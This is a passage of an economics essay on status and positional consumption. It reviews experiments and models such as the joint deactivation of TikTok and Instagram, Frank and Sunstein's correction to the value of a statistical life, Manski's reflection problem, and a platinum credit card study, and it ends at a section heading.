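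Next, the students stated the minimum they would accept if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they chose between having all participants deactivate, themselves included, and having nobody deactivate. This last answer measures PMS and could be negative, meaning that a student would turn down money to have everyone deactivate. One randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and the others would receive just enough to compensate them, so the chooser did not need to worry about making them worse off.

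Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, which seem unlikely to make non-users feel left out. The participants' average answers were as follows.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the final sample | 371 | 235 | 272 |
| Payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Payment required if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
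| Payment required for a joint exit | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who preferred a joint exit at no payment | 60% | 46% | 26% |

On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for a joint exit, and Instagram users would pay $6. The identity gives u(0, X) = −24 − 55 = −79 for TikTok, so the average user would be $79 worse off over four weeks as the only one without the app than if nobody had it. The $55 that the user demands for leaving alone is the difference between losing $79 and losing $24.

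The evidence of an average loss is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The spread of the answers implies a standard error of about $5 for TikTok's −$24 and about $7 for Instagram's −$6, so the true average for Instagram could easily be zero. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to agree to a joint exit. The experiment shows that ICS greatly overstates Instagram's benefit to users, but it does not show that the average user is worse off because the app exists.

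PMS is positive for maps apps, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative numbers. But it is still $32 below ICS for the same apps. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this may be because some students dislike big technology companies or other people's phone use. The gap between the two measures was $21 larger for Instagram than for maps, and $47 larger for TikTok. If the $32 has nothing to do with being left out, and the same $32 is present in the social media answers, removing it would make PMS about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram. ICS would still be far too high, but the average user would no longer be in a trap. This is a sceptical reading, since some people might really suffer from being the only one without a maps app.

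Of the users the researchers approached, 57 percent of those on TikTok and 46 percent of those on Instagram agreed to take part. Those who refused probably like the apps more. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent overall.

The joint exit also never took place. The researchers had said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never reached that share. They acknowledge that their wording may have come close to deception. On average, the Instagram and maps participants put the chance of reaching the target at about 45 percent. Participants whose estimates were above the Instagram median had an average PMS of −$19, while the rest had +$4. Doubt about the exit therefore doesn't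 seem to explain the negative answers, although people who dislike Instagram may also be quicker to believe that others would leave it.

### Is the fear of missing out a concern for status?

The researchers asked users who preferred a world without their platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76 percent of the Instagram users and 40 percent of the TikTok users in this group. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction. A student who leaves Instagram may miss party invitations and not understand her friends' jokes. These losses are real, but they can occur without anyone thinking less of her or ranking above her.

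The second question in the experiment is more relevant to status. The average user would value access to TikTok at $39 if few other students at their university were using it, but at −$24 when everyone uses it. People may enjoy having something that their classmates lack, or they may like the videos but dislike dealing with classmates on the app, which would produce the same answers without any concern for status. The experiment shows that a person's gain from a product can depend heavily on who else has it, but it can't separate the effects of rank, esteem and the wish to be included.

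Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans about luxury brands, which people more plausibly buy for status. Among owners of a luxury brand, 44 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it, as did 69 percent of non-owners. In the same survey, 91 percent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. The questions were hypothetical and involved no money, so the answers suggest that many owners feel trapped but don't measure how much they lose. An iPhone owner could also favour slower releases to spend less on phones.

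A seller can profit by making life worse for people who don't buy. If the watch's maker ran advertisements that raised the harm of not owning one from 80 to 100, customers would pay up to 160 instead of 140. ICS would rise from 40 to 60, while PMS would stay at −40. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who doesn't have an iPhone. Bursztyn, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues followed this with a 2025 working paper on smartphones, *Non-User Utility and Market Power*.

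### Wages for dangerous work

People who buy safety face the opposite problem. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they estimate the value of safety partly from wages. Suppose workers earning $50,000 a year accept $1,000 less for a job that lowers their risk of death by one in a thousand. A thousand such workers would together give up $1 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $1 million.

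Frank and Sunstein (2001) argue in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* that this method undervalues safety. They imagine two workers, Smith and Jones, who can each choose a safe job at $300 a week or a risky job at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Each would also pay $100 a week to earn more than the other, and the same amount to avoid earning less.

If Jones takes the safe job, Smith gets 300 + 100 = 400 from the safe job and 350 + 100 = 450 from the risky one. If Jones takes the risky job, Smith gets 300 + 100 − 100 = 300 from the safe job and 350 from the risky one. Smith is therefore better off with the risky job whichever job Jones takes, and the same is true for Jones. They both take it and end up with 350 each, although they would have had 400 if both had taken the safe job. An analyst who sees them turn down safety that costs $50 will conclude that it is worth less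 than $50 to them, when it is worth $100.

A rule requiring both employers to provide the safe job would cost each worker $50 in pay, but neither worker would fall behind the other. Frank and Sunstein make the same argument for leisure, parental leave and job security. They assume workers pay for these benefits through lower wages, and cite evidence that early workers' compensation programmes reduced non-union workers' pay by roughly what the programmes were worth.

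### From $4 million to between $4.7 and $7 million

When Frank and Sunstein first circulated the argument in a 2000 working paper, agencies valued a statistical life at between $1.5 million and $5.8 million. Frank and Sunstein proposed that where the government used about $4 million, it should use between $4.7 million and $7 million. They called their figures back-of-the-envelope estimates.

The lower figure relies on a Dutch survey, which suggested that a family needs 3.3 percent more income to make up for a 10 percent rise in everyone else's. Someone who would pay $1,000 for extra safety when no one else does should therefore pay about $333 more if everyone else were paying too. But people in the same firm usually share the same safety, so a worker who moves to a safer firm doesn't fall behind his new colleagues. Frank and Sunstein assumed that colleagues make up half of the people a worker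 compares himself with. That halves the correction from 33 percent to 17 percent, which raises $4 million to $4.7 million.

The upper figure comes from pay within firms. In Frank's earlier work, a research chemist who brought in an extra dollar for the employer earned less than 9 cents more, and a car salesperson earned 24 cents more. Frank argues that productive workers accept lower pay in return for ranking above their colleagues, while less productive ones receive extra pay for ranking below them. Estate agents, who spend little time with their colleagues, earned 70 cents more for each extra dollar they brought in.

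Frank and Sunstein assumed that estate agents don't care at all about their rank at work, and that other causes therefore explain the missing 30 cents. They rounded the chemists' figure up to 10 cents and added the 30 back, to get 40. They took this to mean that a chemist would be equally happy with a $4,000 raise for himself alone or a $10,000 raise for the whole group. This implies that more than half the value of a raise comes from getting ahead of others. Applying this to safety, and again assuming that colleagues make up half of the comparison group, gives a correction of 75 percent and a value of $7 million.

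The two ends of the range were calculated differently. If everyone pays $1,333 for safety instead of $1,000, each person's relative position is better than if they had paid $1,333 alone, so each would be willing to pay still more. The calculation for the chemists includes this effect, but the one for the Dutch families does not. Including it in the Dutch calculation gives a correction of 25 percent instead of 17 and raises the low end of the range to $5 million. The working paper's summary called an increase of "25 to 50 percent" conservative.

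Other surveys would have produced a far larger correction. For decades pollsters have asked Americans how much a family needs to get along, and the answers have risen about as fast as average income. If this meant that only relative income matters, people would lose no welfare by giving up income together to pay for safety. Frank and Sunstein rejected this conclusion as too extreme.

### Who compares themselves with whom?

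*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a response to Frank and Sunstein, asks which group people compare themselves with, which of that group's characteristics matter, and how strongly the comparison affects them, and finds the evidence on all three too limited to guide policy. If a chemist values a $4,000 raise for himself alone as much as a $10,000 raise for everyone, he should be willing to spend $6,000 of his own $10,000 raise to stop his colleagues from getting theirs. Some people might do this, but others would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries, and Frank and Sunstein left such altruism out of their calculation.

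The comparison group matters just as much. In *Robert Frank Status and Income*, Friedman (2010) criticized Frank's use of the evidence on pay to defend redistributive taxes, pointing out that this evidence implies a concern with status among the people nearby, not in society as a whole. This is a problem for the $7 million figure too. Frank and Sunstein measured how much chemists care about ranking above their colleagues, but a worker doesn't fall behind colleagues when the whole firm becomes safer. Frank and Sunstein acknowledge that if workers compared themselves only with colleagues, wages would give the right value for safety.

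Their result therefore depends on the assumption, which they didn't test, that people care as much about falling behind friends and neighbours as about falling behind colleagues. It also depends on the share of colleagues in the comparison group. With the chemists' figures, the corrected value is $4 million if everyone in the group is a colleague, $7 million if half are, and $10 million if none are.

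Kniesner and Viscusi took the most sceptical position in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2002), which they published the following year as *Why Relative Economic Position Does Not Matter*. They described Frank and Sunstein's method as a way of adding distributional concerns to policy evaluation. That description doesn't fit the case of Smith and Jones, who have equal incomes before and after a safety rule. The rule redistributes nothing between them, yet safety is worth more than their choices suggest.

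The description fits better when a rule covers only some workers. If the government requires more safety for dental workers alone, their pay falls compared with their friends' pay in other jobs. Frank and Sunstein argue that the friends gain as much relative standing as the dental workers lose, so the social value of the rule is the same as before. But the dental workers now pay for some of the benefit that others receive, and have good reason to oppose it.

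### If people compare safety too

Smith and Jones compare their incomes but not their safety. Suppose they did compare safety, and that being safer than the other was worth s dollars a week and being less safe was as bad as losing s dollars a week. The risky job would be better than the safe one by 50 − s dollars a week, whatever the other worker did. If s were above 50, both workers would take the safe job without any rule.

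An analyst who varied the pay difference would find the workers indifferent between the jobs when it equals s, and would conclude that safety is worth s dollars. Its true value to the two workers together is still 100. The estimate would be zero at s = 0 and correct at s = 100, where safety comparisons matter as much as income comparisons. At s = 150 it would be too high, and the workers would be buying too much safety.

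We can state the general condition using the additive form of utility from the previous section. Let g be the degree of positionality of income and k that of safety. When one worker buys extra safety, its full value counts, and so does the full value of the money given up. When everyone buys it, nobody becomes safer than anyone else or poorer than anyone else. The safety keeps only 1 − k of its value, and the money keeps only 1 − g. Leaving aside comparisons with colleagues who share the same safety, this gives

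value when everyone buys = value inferred from individual choices × (1 − k)/(1 − g)

If the inferred value is $4 million and g is 0.4, which is close to what Alpizar and colleagues found among Costa Rican students, the corrected value is $6.7 million when people don't compare safety at all (k = 0). The corrected value falls to $5.3 million at k = 0.2, $4 million at k = 0.4 and $2.7 million at k = 0.6. With g = 0.5 and k = 0, the corrected value is twice the inferred one. The learner in the working-hours example overrated consumption relative to leisure by the same factor.

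Frank and Sunstein's conclusion therefore still holds if people compare their safety with others', as long as they compare income more. They accept that a dangerous job probably seems less objectionable where similar dangers are common. But they expect k to be small because people can't easily observe how safe someone else's job is, and because safety is valuable whatever others have. Both reasons are plausible, but neither gives a value for k. *Three Questions* concludes that the direction of the correction is theoretically ambiguous, and the formula supports this. Justifying a higher official value requires evidence that k is below g, and justifying any particular figure requires estimates of both.

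Even a correct estimate might not predict the effect of a rule. Frank and Sunstein mention in a footnote that if a rule made everyone's job safer and reduced everyone's pay, some workers might take overtime or a second job to get ahead again. These workers would gain safety but lose some leisure, another good they may already be choosing too little of.

### Parties nobody wants to attend

Sunstein returned to the subject in 2024 in *Goods That People Buy But Wish Did Not Exist*. One of his examples is a party that every guest would like the host to cancel. They all go, because staying away could damage a friendship. Others include high heels, men's ties and Barbie dolls. He saw limited scope for legal remedies, but thought they might be appropriate when someone manoeuvres people into buying a thing they don't enjoy just to avoid the unwanted signal that not buying it would send.

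Unlike the watch, the party hurts a guest who stays at home because the host may conclude that he doesn't value the friendship, not because others' enjoyment lowers his rank. If the host cancels, nobody can infer anything from the guest's absence. In the surplus identity, u(0, X) is negative because of what people infer, as in the signalling models. The guest would feel much less pressure to attend on a day when most guests had a good excuse.

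In his reply, *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?* (2024), Frank agreed with Sunstein's analysis but considered ties and dull parties minor cases of a much larger problem. In his main example, parents may accept a riskier job at higher pay to outbid other families for houses near good schools. When many do so, house prices rise and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half, so the parents have given up safety without gaining anything.

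Frank also argues that the usual justifications for safety rules are weaker than they look. One is that powerful employers refuse to provide protection. But if a guard rail for a lathe costs $30 a week to maintain and is worth $50 a week to the worker, even a greedy employer has a reason to install it, because installing it and cutting the worker's pay by $40 makes both of them $10 better off. Another is that workers don't know the risks, but coal miners knew about black lung disease because members of their families had been dying of it for generations. Frank concludes that concern with relative position is the simplest explanation for why even the poorest countries regulate safety at work.

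This reasoning shows that other explanations don't cover every case, but it doesn't measure how much relative position matters. The guard-rail example also assumes that the employer can cut the worker's pay, which is impossible if the worker already earns the legal minimum. Frank observes that safety rules have the most effect in low-wage jobs such as fast food and unskilled factory work. In those jobs, even if workers never compared themselves with anyone, an employer might leave out a guard rail that is worth its cost.

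To reduce competition for status more broadly, Frank proposes replacing the income tax with a steeply progressive tax on what each family spends. A family would subtract its savings and a standard deduction from its income, and pay tax on the rest. He expects people to buy smaller houses and cheaper cars without feeling worse off, because everyone else would do the same. *Assume the Positional*, a critique of his earlier arguments for such taxes, accepts that positional goods are scarce but contends that various mechanisms already limit the waste from competing for them. It adds that his case depends on contestable assumptions, including that comparisons of happiness over time are informative and that voluntary arrangements fail to solve the problem.

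Frank's 2024 essay repeats the range of $4.7 million to $7 million without revising it. But safety rules matter most in low-wage jobs, where there is reason to expect a smaller correction. He and Sunstein wrote in 2001 that absolute income may matter most for very poor workers. If so, g is low for many of the people the rules protect, and their wages may give a more accurate value for safety than the wages of the research chemists used for the upper estimate.

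## Can market data alone tell status from taste?

Correcting for status requires an estimate of how much people care about it. Ordinary purchase records are the easiest place to look, but most purchases have several possible motives. A man who buys a luxury car may want his neighbours' admiration, or he may like the quiet cabin. If the admiration is worth $10,000 to him and the quiet $5,000, he will pay the same premium as a buyer for whom the figures are reversed. Looking at what his neighbours drive might seem to help, since people who compete for status should respond to one another.

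### Neighbours who buy alike

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes two explanations for why members of a group tend to behave alike. One is endogenous effects, where a person is more likely to do something because it is common in the group. The other is correlated effects, where the members have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings. Neighbours who all drive large cars may be keeping up with each other, or they may have chosen the same suburb because they share tastes, or they may all live far from a bus stop.

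Manski calls this the reflection problem. Suppose you saw a person and his mirror image move at almost the same moment. If you knew nothing about optics, you couldn't tell which one made the other move, however many times you watched.

The problem remains even if neighbours have no hidden similarities, as Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows. Let y be a household's spending on cars, m the average spending in its neighbourhood and z its income. A simple model is

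y = β·m + γ·z + other influences that average out to zero

where β measures the neighbours' influence. Averaging over the neighbourhood gives m = γ·(average income)/(1 − β). Suppose that everyone in a neighbourhood has the same income, and that each extra dollar of income goes with 20 cents more spending on cars. The data fit γ = 0.2 and β = 0, in which case neighbours have no influence. They fit γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 equally well, and then a household spends 50 cents more for every extra dollar its neighbours spend.

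If average income is instead the same in every neighbourhood, average spending is too, and without variation in it we can't estimate β. We can estimate β only between these extremes. Suppose an extra dollar of income goes with 10 cents more spending when we compare households within a neighbourhood, and with 20 cents more when we compare neighbourhood averages. Then γ is 0.1 and γ/(1 − β) is 0.2, so β is 0.5. But if richer neighbourhoods attract car lovers, we could see the same figures even if β were zero.

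The calculation also assumes that people compare themselves with their neighbours, and Manski proves that data on behaviour can't reveal the comparison group. For example, records of pupils' ability, ethnicity and achievement are consistent with pupils following others of the same ability and ethnicity, with ability having no direct effect, but also with pupils not influencing each other at all. Manski thinks such ambiguity is why disputes can persist, like the one between Milton Friedman and Duesenberry, whose theory of saving rested on comparison with others.

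### Three explanations for one shopper's reversal

Manski's model assumes a particular formula for influence. Revealed-preference tests assume much less, and economists have extended them to people who care about others' purchases or about prices.

The shopper in the earlier example bought two packets of biscuits and four boxes of chocolates when biscuits cost $1 and chocolates $2, and four packets and two boxes when the prices were swapped. Her choices violate the generalized axiom because each week she spent $10 when she could have bought the other week's basket for $8.

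Deb (2008), in *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption*, lets the shopper's utility depend on her neighbour's basket as well. If the neighbour bought the same things in both weeks, the contradiction remains. But if he bought even one more packet of biscuits in the second week, it disappears, because she might prefer chocolates when he has five packets and biscuits when he has six. Deb proves that utility functions of this kind can explain a set of data if and only if each person's choices satisfy the generalized axiom across the occasions on which everyone else consumed exactly the same things. Other people's consumption is hardly ever identical twice, so the theory rules out very little, and it rules out nothing if the analyst sees only people's incomes and the market's total purchases.

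The contradiction can also disappear if the shopper values a good partly for its price. *Revealed preferences for diamond goods* (Cosaert, 2013) studies goods of this kind. Suppose the shopper cares about the number of packets of biscuits and the dollar value of the chocolates. In the first week she bought two packets and $8 worth of chocolates. In the second week that combination would have cost $12, more than the $10 she spent, so her choice of four packets and $2 worth of chocolates no longer contradicts the first.

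But the explanation works just as well if the goods are swapped, so that she values biscuits by their price and chocolates by the number of boxes. Her purchases therefore can't show which good brings prestige, or whether either does. Both versions also involve rather strange behaviour. In the first, she buys more biscuits when their price doubles, and in the second, she buys fewer chocolates when their price halves. The axiom permits this, so it can't reject either version.

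### Limiting how people can influence each other

To give the theory more content, Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, assumes that a single function, called a potential, captures everyone's incentives. Whenever one person changes their own consumption, their utility changes by exactly as much as the potential does. With smooth utility functions, this requires that what I buy affect the value of your next unit as much as what you buy affects the value of mine.

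In Deb's example, the Smiths and the Joneses both want a better car than the other family has, and the status part of their utility is the same. But the Smiths enjoy expensive dinners so much that they settle for a minivan. If their taste for dinners is strong enough, it will look as though only the Joneses are competing.

With two observations, assuming a potential rules out nothing that the unrestricted theory allows. The theory becomes more testable when the potential must also be concave, meaning roughly that extra consumption never adds more to it than earlier consumption did. Concavity comes free in Afriat's theorem, but here it is a real restriction. The test looks for a value V of the potential in each period, and a positive weight λ for each person in each period, such that for every pair of periods s and t

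V(s) ≤ V(t) + the sum over people of λ(t)·[cost at period t's prices of what the person bought in s − what the person spent in t]

Suppose the neighbour made the same reversal as the shopper. Each term in square brackets is then −2, whichever week we start from, so V would have to be lower in each week than in the other, which is impossible. If the neighbour instead bought the $8 basket each week, his terms are +2. They can offset hers, and the data pass.

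The restriction therefore rejects two people who switch together, as they might in a fad. A strictly concave potential also allows only one equilibrium, so it excludes cases like the two identical towns that differ in their giving. A failed test could simply mean that people influence each other in ways the model forbids. Passing isn't evidence of a concern for status either, because people who ignore each other and have ordinary concave utility functions also pass. Their potential is the sum of their utilities.

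### Twenty choices about a river charity

To compare motives directly, the analyst has to specify each one and observe the same person many times. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (2012), in *Testing Motives for Charitable Giving*, did this with 120 students at Williams College. Each student divided tokens 20 times between themselves and a small organization that looks after the local river. The number of tokens and their value to the student and to the organization varied across choices. Before each choice, the student saw how an earlier participant had divided the same number of tokens at the same values.

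In every model, students like having money. The models differ in whether students also care about the charity's total, their own gift, or how their gift or remaining money compares with the earlier participant's. The test extends Afriat's by assigning a marginal value to everything the student cares about in the model, not only to money. For each of the 20 choices, a computer looks for a utility level and marginal values that fit the prices the student faced and the utility levels of the other choices. As in Afriat's test, the conditions are linear inequalities.

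Tests of flexible models are easier to pass, so Deb and colleagues calculated how often random choices would pass each test and subtracted this share from the students' pass rate. They left out one student who had misunderstood the task.

| What students care about besides their own money | Students who passed | Random choices that passed | Difference (points) | Difference in comparison group (points) |
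|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gift | 49.6% | 0.04% | 49.5 | 47.2 |
| Charity's total | 58.0% | 0.3% | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Charity's total and own gift | 73.9% | 1.7% | 72.2 | 87.7 |
| Charity's total and giving more than the other | 84.0% | 3.9% | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| Charity's total and having more money than the other | 85.7% | 4.6% | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Charity's total, own gift and having more money | 91.6% | 11.2% | 80.4 | 82.2 |
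| Charity's total, giving more and having more money | 94.1% | 20.4% | 73.7 | 75.0 |

The best model after the adjustment combines concern for the charity with a wish to have more money than the other participant. It explains the choices of 102 students, compared with 88 for the best model without social comparison. The 27 students who never gave anything pass every test, and excluding them increases the adjusted lead from 9 points to 12.

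The last column comes from 36 other students who saw amounts that the experimenters had made up. For these students, the models with social comparisons did no better than the one without them, which Deb and colleagues take as further evidence that comparison with real people matters. But the contrast depends on very few students. Of the 36, 33 passed the test for the model based on the charity's total and the student's own gift. When the model used giving more than the other person instead of own gift, 34 passed, and when it used having more money than the other person, 32 passed.

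Even in the larger group, the results provide little evidence about esteem. Deb and colleagues told the students that no later participant would see their choices, so the students had little chance to impress anyone. A wish for rank could explain the results, but students may also have used the earlier gift as a guide to what was fair. Simple imitation is less likely, since students gave on average 14 cents less for each extra dollar the earlier participant had given.

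### Goods people value for their price

Ordinary survey data rarely record what a person knew about others' choices, but they do record prices. Cosaert studied the 81 single people who reported their spending in each of 11 rounds of a Russian household survey between 1994 and 2006. He gave each good a weight from 0, where the person cares only about its quantity, to 1, where its worth to the person rises in proportion to its price. If every good has a weight of 1, people just want to spend as much as they can, so any set of purchases fits the model.

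With all the weights at zero, 58 percent of the Russians passed the standard test, but so did 51 percent of randomly generated purchase histories, a difference of 7 points. Cosaert then gave full weight to visible goods (clothing, luxuries, restaurant meals, and alcohol and tobacco) and kept the weight at zero for food at home and fuel. The difference rose to 13 points. It reached 21 points, the highest he found, when he allowed people to care about both quantity and price and gave food and fuel a weight of 0.25.

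A concern for status would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The improvement from 7 to 13 points means that 54 people passed instead of 47, and the 21 points are the best result from 25 combinations of weights in the more flexible model. When Cosaert varied the weight on one kind of good at a time, the fit got worse as the weight on food at home or fuel rose, as expected. But it hardly changed with the weight on luxuries, where concern for status ought to be easiest to find.

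People can also value a high price for reasons unrelated to rank or public esteem. They may take it as a sign of quality, or they may want to give an expensive present, such as a ring that a man's wife never wears in public. Cosaert mentions a study of diamonds in which buyers paid 18 percent more for a half-carat stone than for one just under half a carat. The difference in size can hardly explain the higher price, but buyers may have wanted to please one person or may have liked the round number. Cosaert accepts that separating status from these motives would require data on the quality of goods and on other people's budgets.

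### Do people spend more on visible goods as they get richer?

Cosaert used a ranking from Heffetz (2011), *A test of conspicuous consumption*, to decide which goods were visible. In 480 interviews, respondents said whether they would notice if another household spent more than average on something, and how quickly. Tobacco ranked first, clothing third, jewellery fifth, restaurant meals seventh, food at home fourteenth and petrol twenty-first.

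In Heffetz's model, richer people spend on what others can see to show that they are rich. A visible good should therefore have a higher income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1 percent. Visibility predicted up to a third of the differences in elasticity between goods. *Expenditure Visibility and Consumer Behavior*, a follow-up with about 3,000 respondents, found that the ranking of goods by visibility had changed little in ten years. Because a habit such as smoking can be easy to see without being admired, respondents were also asked whether unusually high or low spending makes a good or bad impression. With these additional measures, Heffetz could explain three-quarters or more of the differences, although four measures will always fit the same data at least as well as one.

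The rival explanation is that visible goods may be the kind that people enjoy more of once they have met their basic needs. Someone who gets a raise may eat out more because she is tired of cooking. Restaurants are visible because people eat there together, but she might go just as often if no acquaintance could find out. To rule this out, an analyst would need to compare goods that differ in visibility but that people otherwise have the same reasons to want more of as they get richer.

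Comparing similar products brings us closer to telling status from taste. Chao and Schor (1998), in *Empirical tests of status consumption*, used women's cosmetics. A woman may take out her lipstick at a restaurant table, where others can see the brand, but she washes her face at home. If buyers paid for a prestigious brand of lipstick but not for an equally prestigious facial cleanser, concern for status would be a natural explanation. But they might also find that expensive lipsticks feel better or come in nicer colours, while all cleansers seem much the same.

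### Visible spending and the income of one's group

A different approach holds the goods fixed and compares people whose reasons to display wealth differ. Observers who don't know a stranger's income may guess it from the average for the stranger's group. Someone from a poor group then has more to gain by displaying wealth than someone with the same income from a rich group. Charles, Hurst and Roussanov (2008), in *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, tested this with American data on clothing, jewellery and cars. According to a passage from the paper quoted on the website Econlib, Black and Hispanic households spent about 30 percent more on these goods than White households with the same long-run income, or roughly $2,300 more a year.

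A difference in tastes between racial groups could produce the same gap. Charles and colleagues also compared people of the same race in different states, and found that visible spending falls as the income of a person's own racial group in the state rises. This was true for each racial group, and differences in group income explained most of the gap between races. Stable racial differences in taste can't account for a pattern within one race. But low-income states may differ in other ways. For instance, people there may live further from work and need better cars. Charles and colleagues grant that tastes might explain part of the racial gap.

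Bertrand and Morse, in *Trickledown Consumption*, report what looks like the opposite pattern and also attribute it to status. They find that when top incomes in an American state rise, households that are not rich spend a larger share of their budgets on visible goods. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns the average income of a person's own racial group and the second concerns the incomes of the rich. But together they mean that a concern for status can predict either more or less visible spending when other people get richer, depending on whom people compare themselves with. Manski showed that we can't identify this comparison group from behaviour alone.

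Tamgaç and Caner (2020), in *Do Relative Concerns Matter?*, looked for the same effect in Turkey between 2003 and 2012. When rich households spent more on restaurants and personal care, other households with the same education did too, but this did not happen in less visible categories. Tamgaç and Caner chose their method to avoid the reflection problem, but correlated effects could still explain much of the result. They report that the number of Turkish restaurants had grown from about 150,000 to more than 600,000 in ten years, and that international brands had run massive campaigns for beauty products. Both changes would lead rich and poorer households to spend more on the same things even if neither group paid attention to the other.

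A lottery can help separate a neighbour's influence from shared tastes or surroundings. The Dutch postcode lottery awards prizes to a randomly chosen postcode, so winners should not differ systematically from other people in either respect. Tamgaç and Caner describe a study by Peter Kuhn and colleagues, which found that people who hadn't won but lived next door to a winner were noticeably more likely to buy a car in the following six months. Their neighbour's win therefore seems to have affected what they bought, but it is unclear why. They may have wanted to keep up, but they may also have ridden in the winner's new car and noticed what their own lacked, or bought the winner's old one. To isolate prestige, researchers must vary it while keeping the product the same, as Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues did in *Status Goods* by offering a platinum credit card and a plain card with identical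 benefits.

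## How do experiments measure the demand for status and recognition?

Sales records don't show how much buyers value a car's prestige and how much they value its quiet cabin, but an experimenter can change one and keep the other the same. The cheapest way is to ask people to imagine societies that differ only in what the respondent and everyone else have. Offering real products or real publicity costs more, but it gives people a reason to answer carefully.

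### Choosing a society for a grandchild

Alpizar and colleagues describe a survey of American students that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998. Students chose between having one week of holiday while others had none and having two weeks while others averaged four. Only 20 percent chose the single week. For income, 48 percent preferred the society in which they would earn less but rank higher. Students cared most about their relative standing in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holidays.

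Asking one question per good shows only whether a person's degree of positionality is above or below a threshold, which is 0.25 for these holidays in the additive form.

Alpizar and colleagues asked several questions about each good to narrow this down. They had 325 students at the University of Costa Rica choose a society for an imaginary grandchild, to help them set aside their own circumstances. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average income was 360,000. In society B, the average was lower (the published thresholds imply 240,000), and the grandchild's income fell with each question. A student who accepted 285,000 colones in society B but refused 270,000 had a degree between 0.125 and 0.25.

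Few of these students had a degree near the average of 0.40 to 0.45. For 44 percent, the degree was below 0.1. Another 31 percent chose society B every time, even when the grandchild would earn only 200,000 colones a month there, a third less than in society A. Both incomes are five-sixths of their society's average, so under the ratio form these students gave up 100,000 colones a month without improving the grandchild's relative position.

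Some students may really have such strong preferences. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that others used a shortcut, such as always picking the society with the better relative position, to avoid weighing each pair. Students may also have wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. In that case their answers partly reflect self-image, which the questions were not designed to measure.

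When asking about particular goods, the researchers said the grandchild's employer would provide them as a benefit, because otherwise the grandchild could choose how much to spend on them. The median degree of positionality was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing, between 0.25 and 0.5 for income, and below 0.25 for insurance and holidays. Frank predicted this order, with visible goods at the top. But insurance and holidays were more positional than Alpizar and colleagues had expected.

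The earlier working-hours example set the degree for leisure at zero, but even a small degree changes the result. If the degree is 0.5 for consumption and 0.2 for leisure, people work about 62 percent of the day instead of 67 percent. The best common working day is still half the day, so there is less overwork to correct.

About half of the Costa Ricans chose relative advantage in holidays, compared with only 20 percent of the Americans at the same threshold. The two groups may differ, but they also answered different questions. The American students were choosing for themselves, and their positional option left everyone else with no holiday at all, which some may have found unkind. Nobody in either survey received the society they chose, so a careless answer had no consequences. Real stakes are hard to arrange because an experimenter would have to change what everyone else has, as researchers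 tried to do when they offered students a joint exit from TikTok.

### A platinum card and a plain card with the same benefits

It is easier to change how a product looks. For *Status Goods*, Bursztyn and colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank that issues classic, gold and platinum credit cards. The platinum card is dark purple with its name in large letters across the front. New customers normally need an income of about $35,500 a year to get one, and a tenth of the bank's card customers qualify. The researchers showed pictures of the gold and platinum cards to 500 people outside markets in the Jakarta area, and 59 percent knew which one required the higher income. Among those who had a credit card or had seen a platinum one before, 71 percent knew.

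In September 2015 the bank's callers reached 835 gold-card customers and offered them an upgrade for about $26 a year on top of their current fee. They offered 271 customers every platinum benefit, including the higher credit limit, on a new gold card that looked just like the old one. They offered 281 others the same benefits on a platinum card. Callers told both groups that the bank had picked them at random, so that customers would not take the offer as a sign of their standing. The upgrade was accepted by 13.7 percent of those offered the gold card and 21.0 percent of those offered the platinum card.

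Bursztyn and colleagues used a discount to estimate roughly how much customers valued the platinum card's status. The bank called back customers who had declined the plain card after hearing the price, and offered it for about $6 less. The researchers estimate that this discount would have raised acceptance by 3.7 points, about half the effect of the platinum card. From these figures they calculate that the average customer valued the platinum card's status at about $15.50 a year. They call this result only suggestive because the bank did not assign the discount at random. A second call might persuade some people regardless of the price, while others might decline to avoid seeming cheap.

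Few customers seem to have turned down the plain card because they doubted that the benefits were the same or felt insulted. In a follow-up survey of people who had declined it, only 1 percent doubted the benefits and none said they were offended. However, some of the gap may come from the sales talk or the purple design. Callers described the platinum card as elegantly designed and added, "I'm sure everybody will notice the difference when they see it!", but they said nothing similar about the plain card.

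In the bank's records on 2,492 customers, gold-card holders made about 11 percent of their transactions in restaurants, bars, clubs and similar places, whether their credit limit was 20 million or 30 million rupiah. The share was 18 percent for platinum holders with a limit of 40 million and 19 percent for those with 50 million. If the share were higher for platinum holders only because richer people use cards more in restaurants, it should also have risen with the limit within each type of card.

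A survey of 362 of these customers found no significant difference in how often platinum and gold holders ate out. Platinum holders seem instead to pay with their platinum card in place of cash or another card. Almost half of them owned a card that gave money back on purchases, while the platinum card gave no discount in restaurants. Their choice is consistent with wanting companions to see the card. But the bank did not assign the cards at random, so people who like to be seen may be more likely to get a platinum card.

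### When more people qualify

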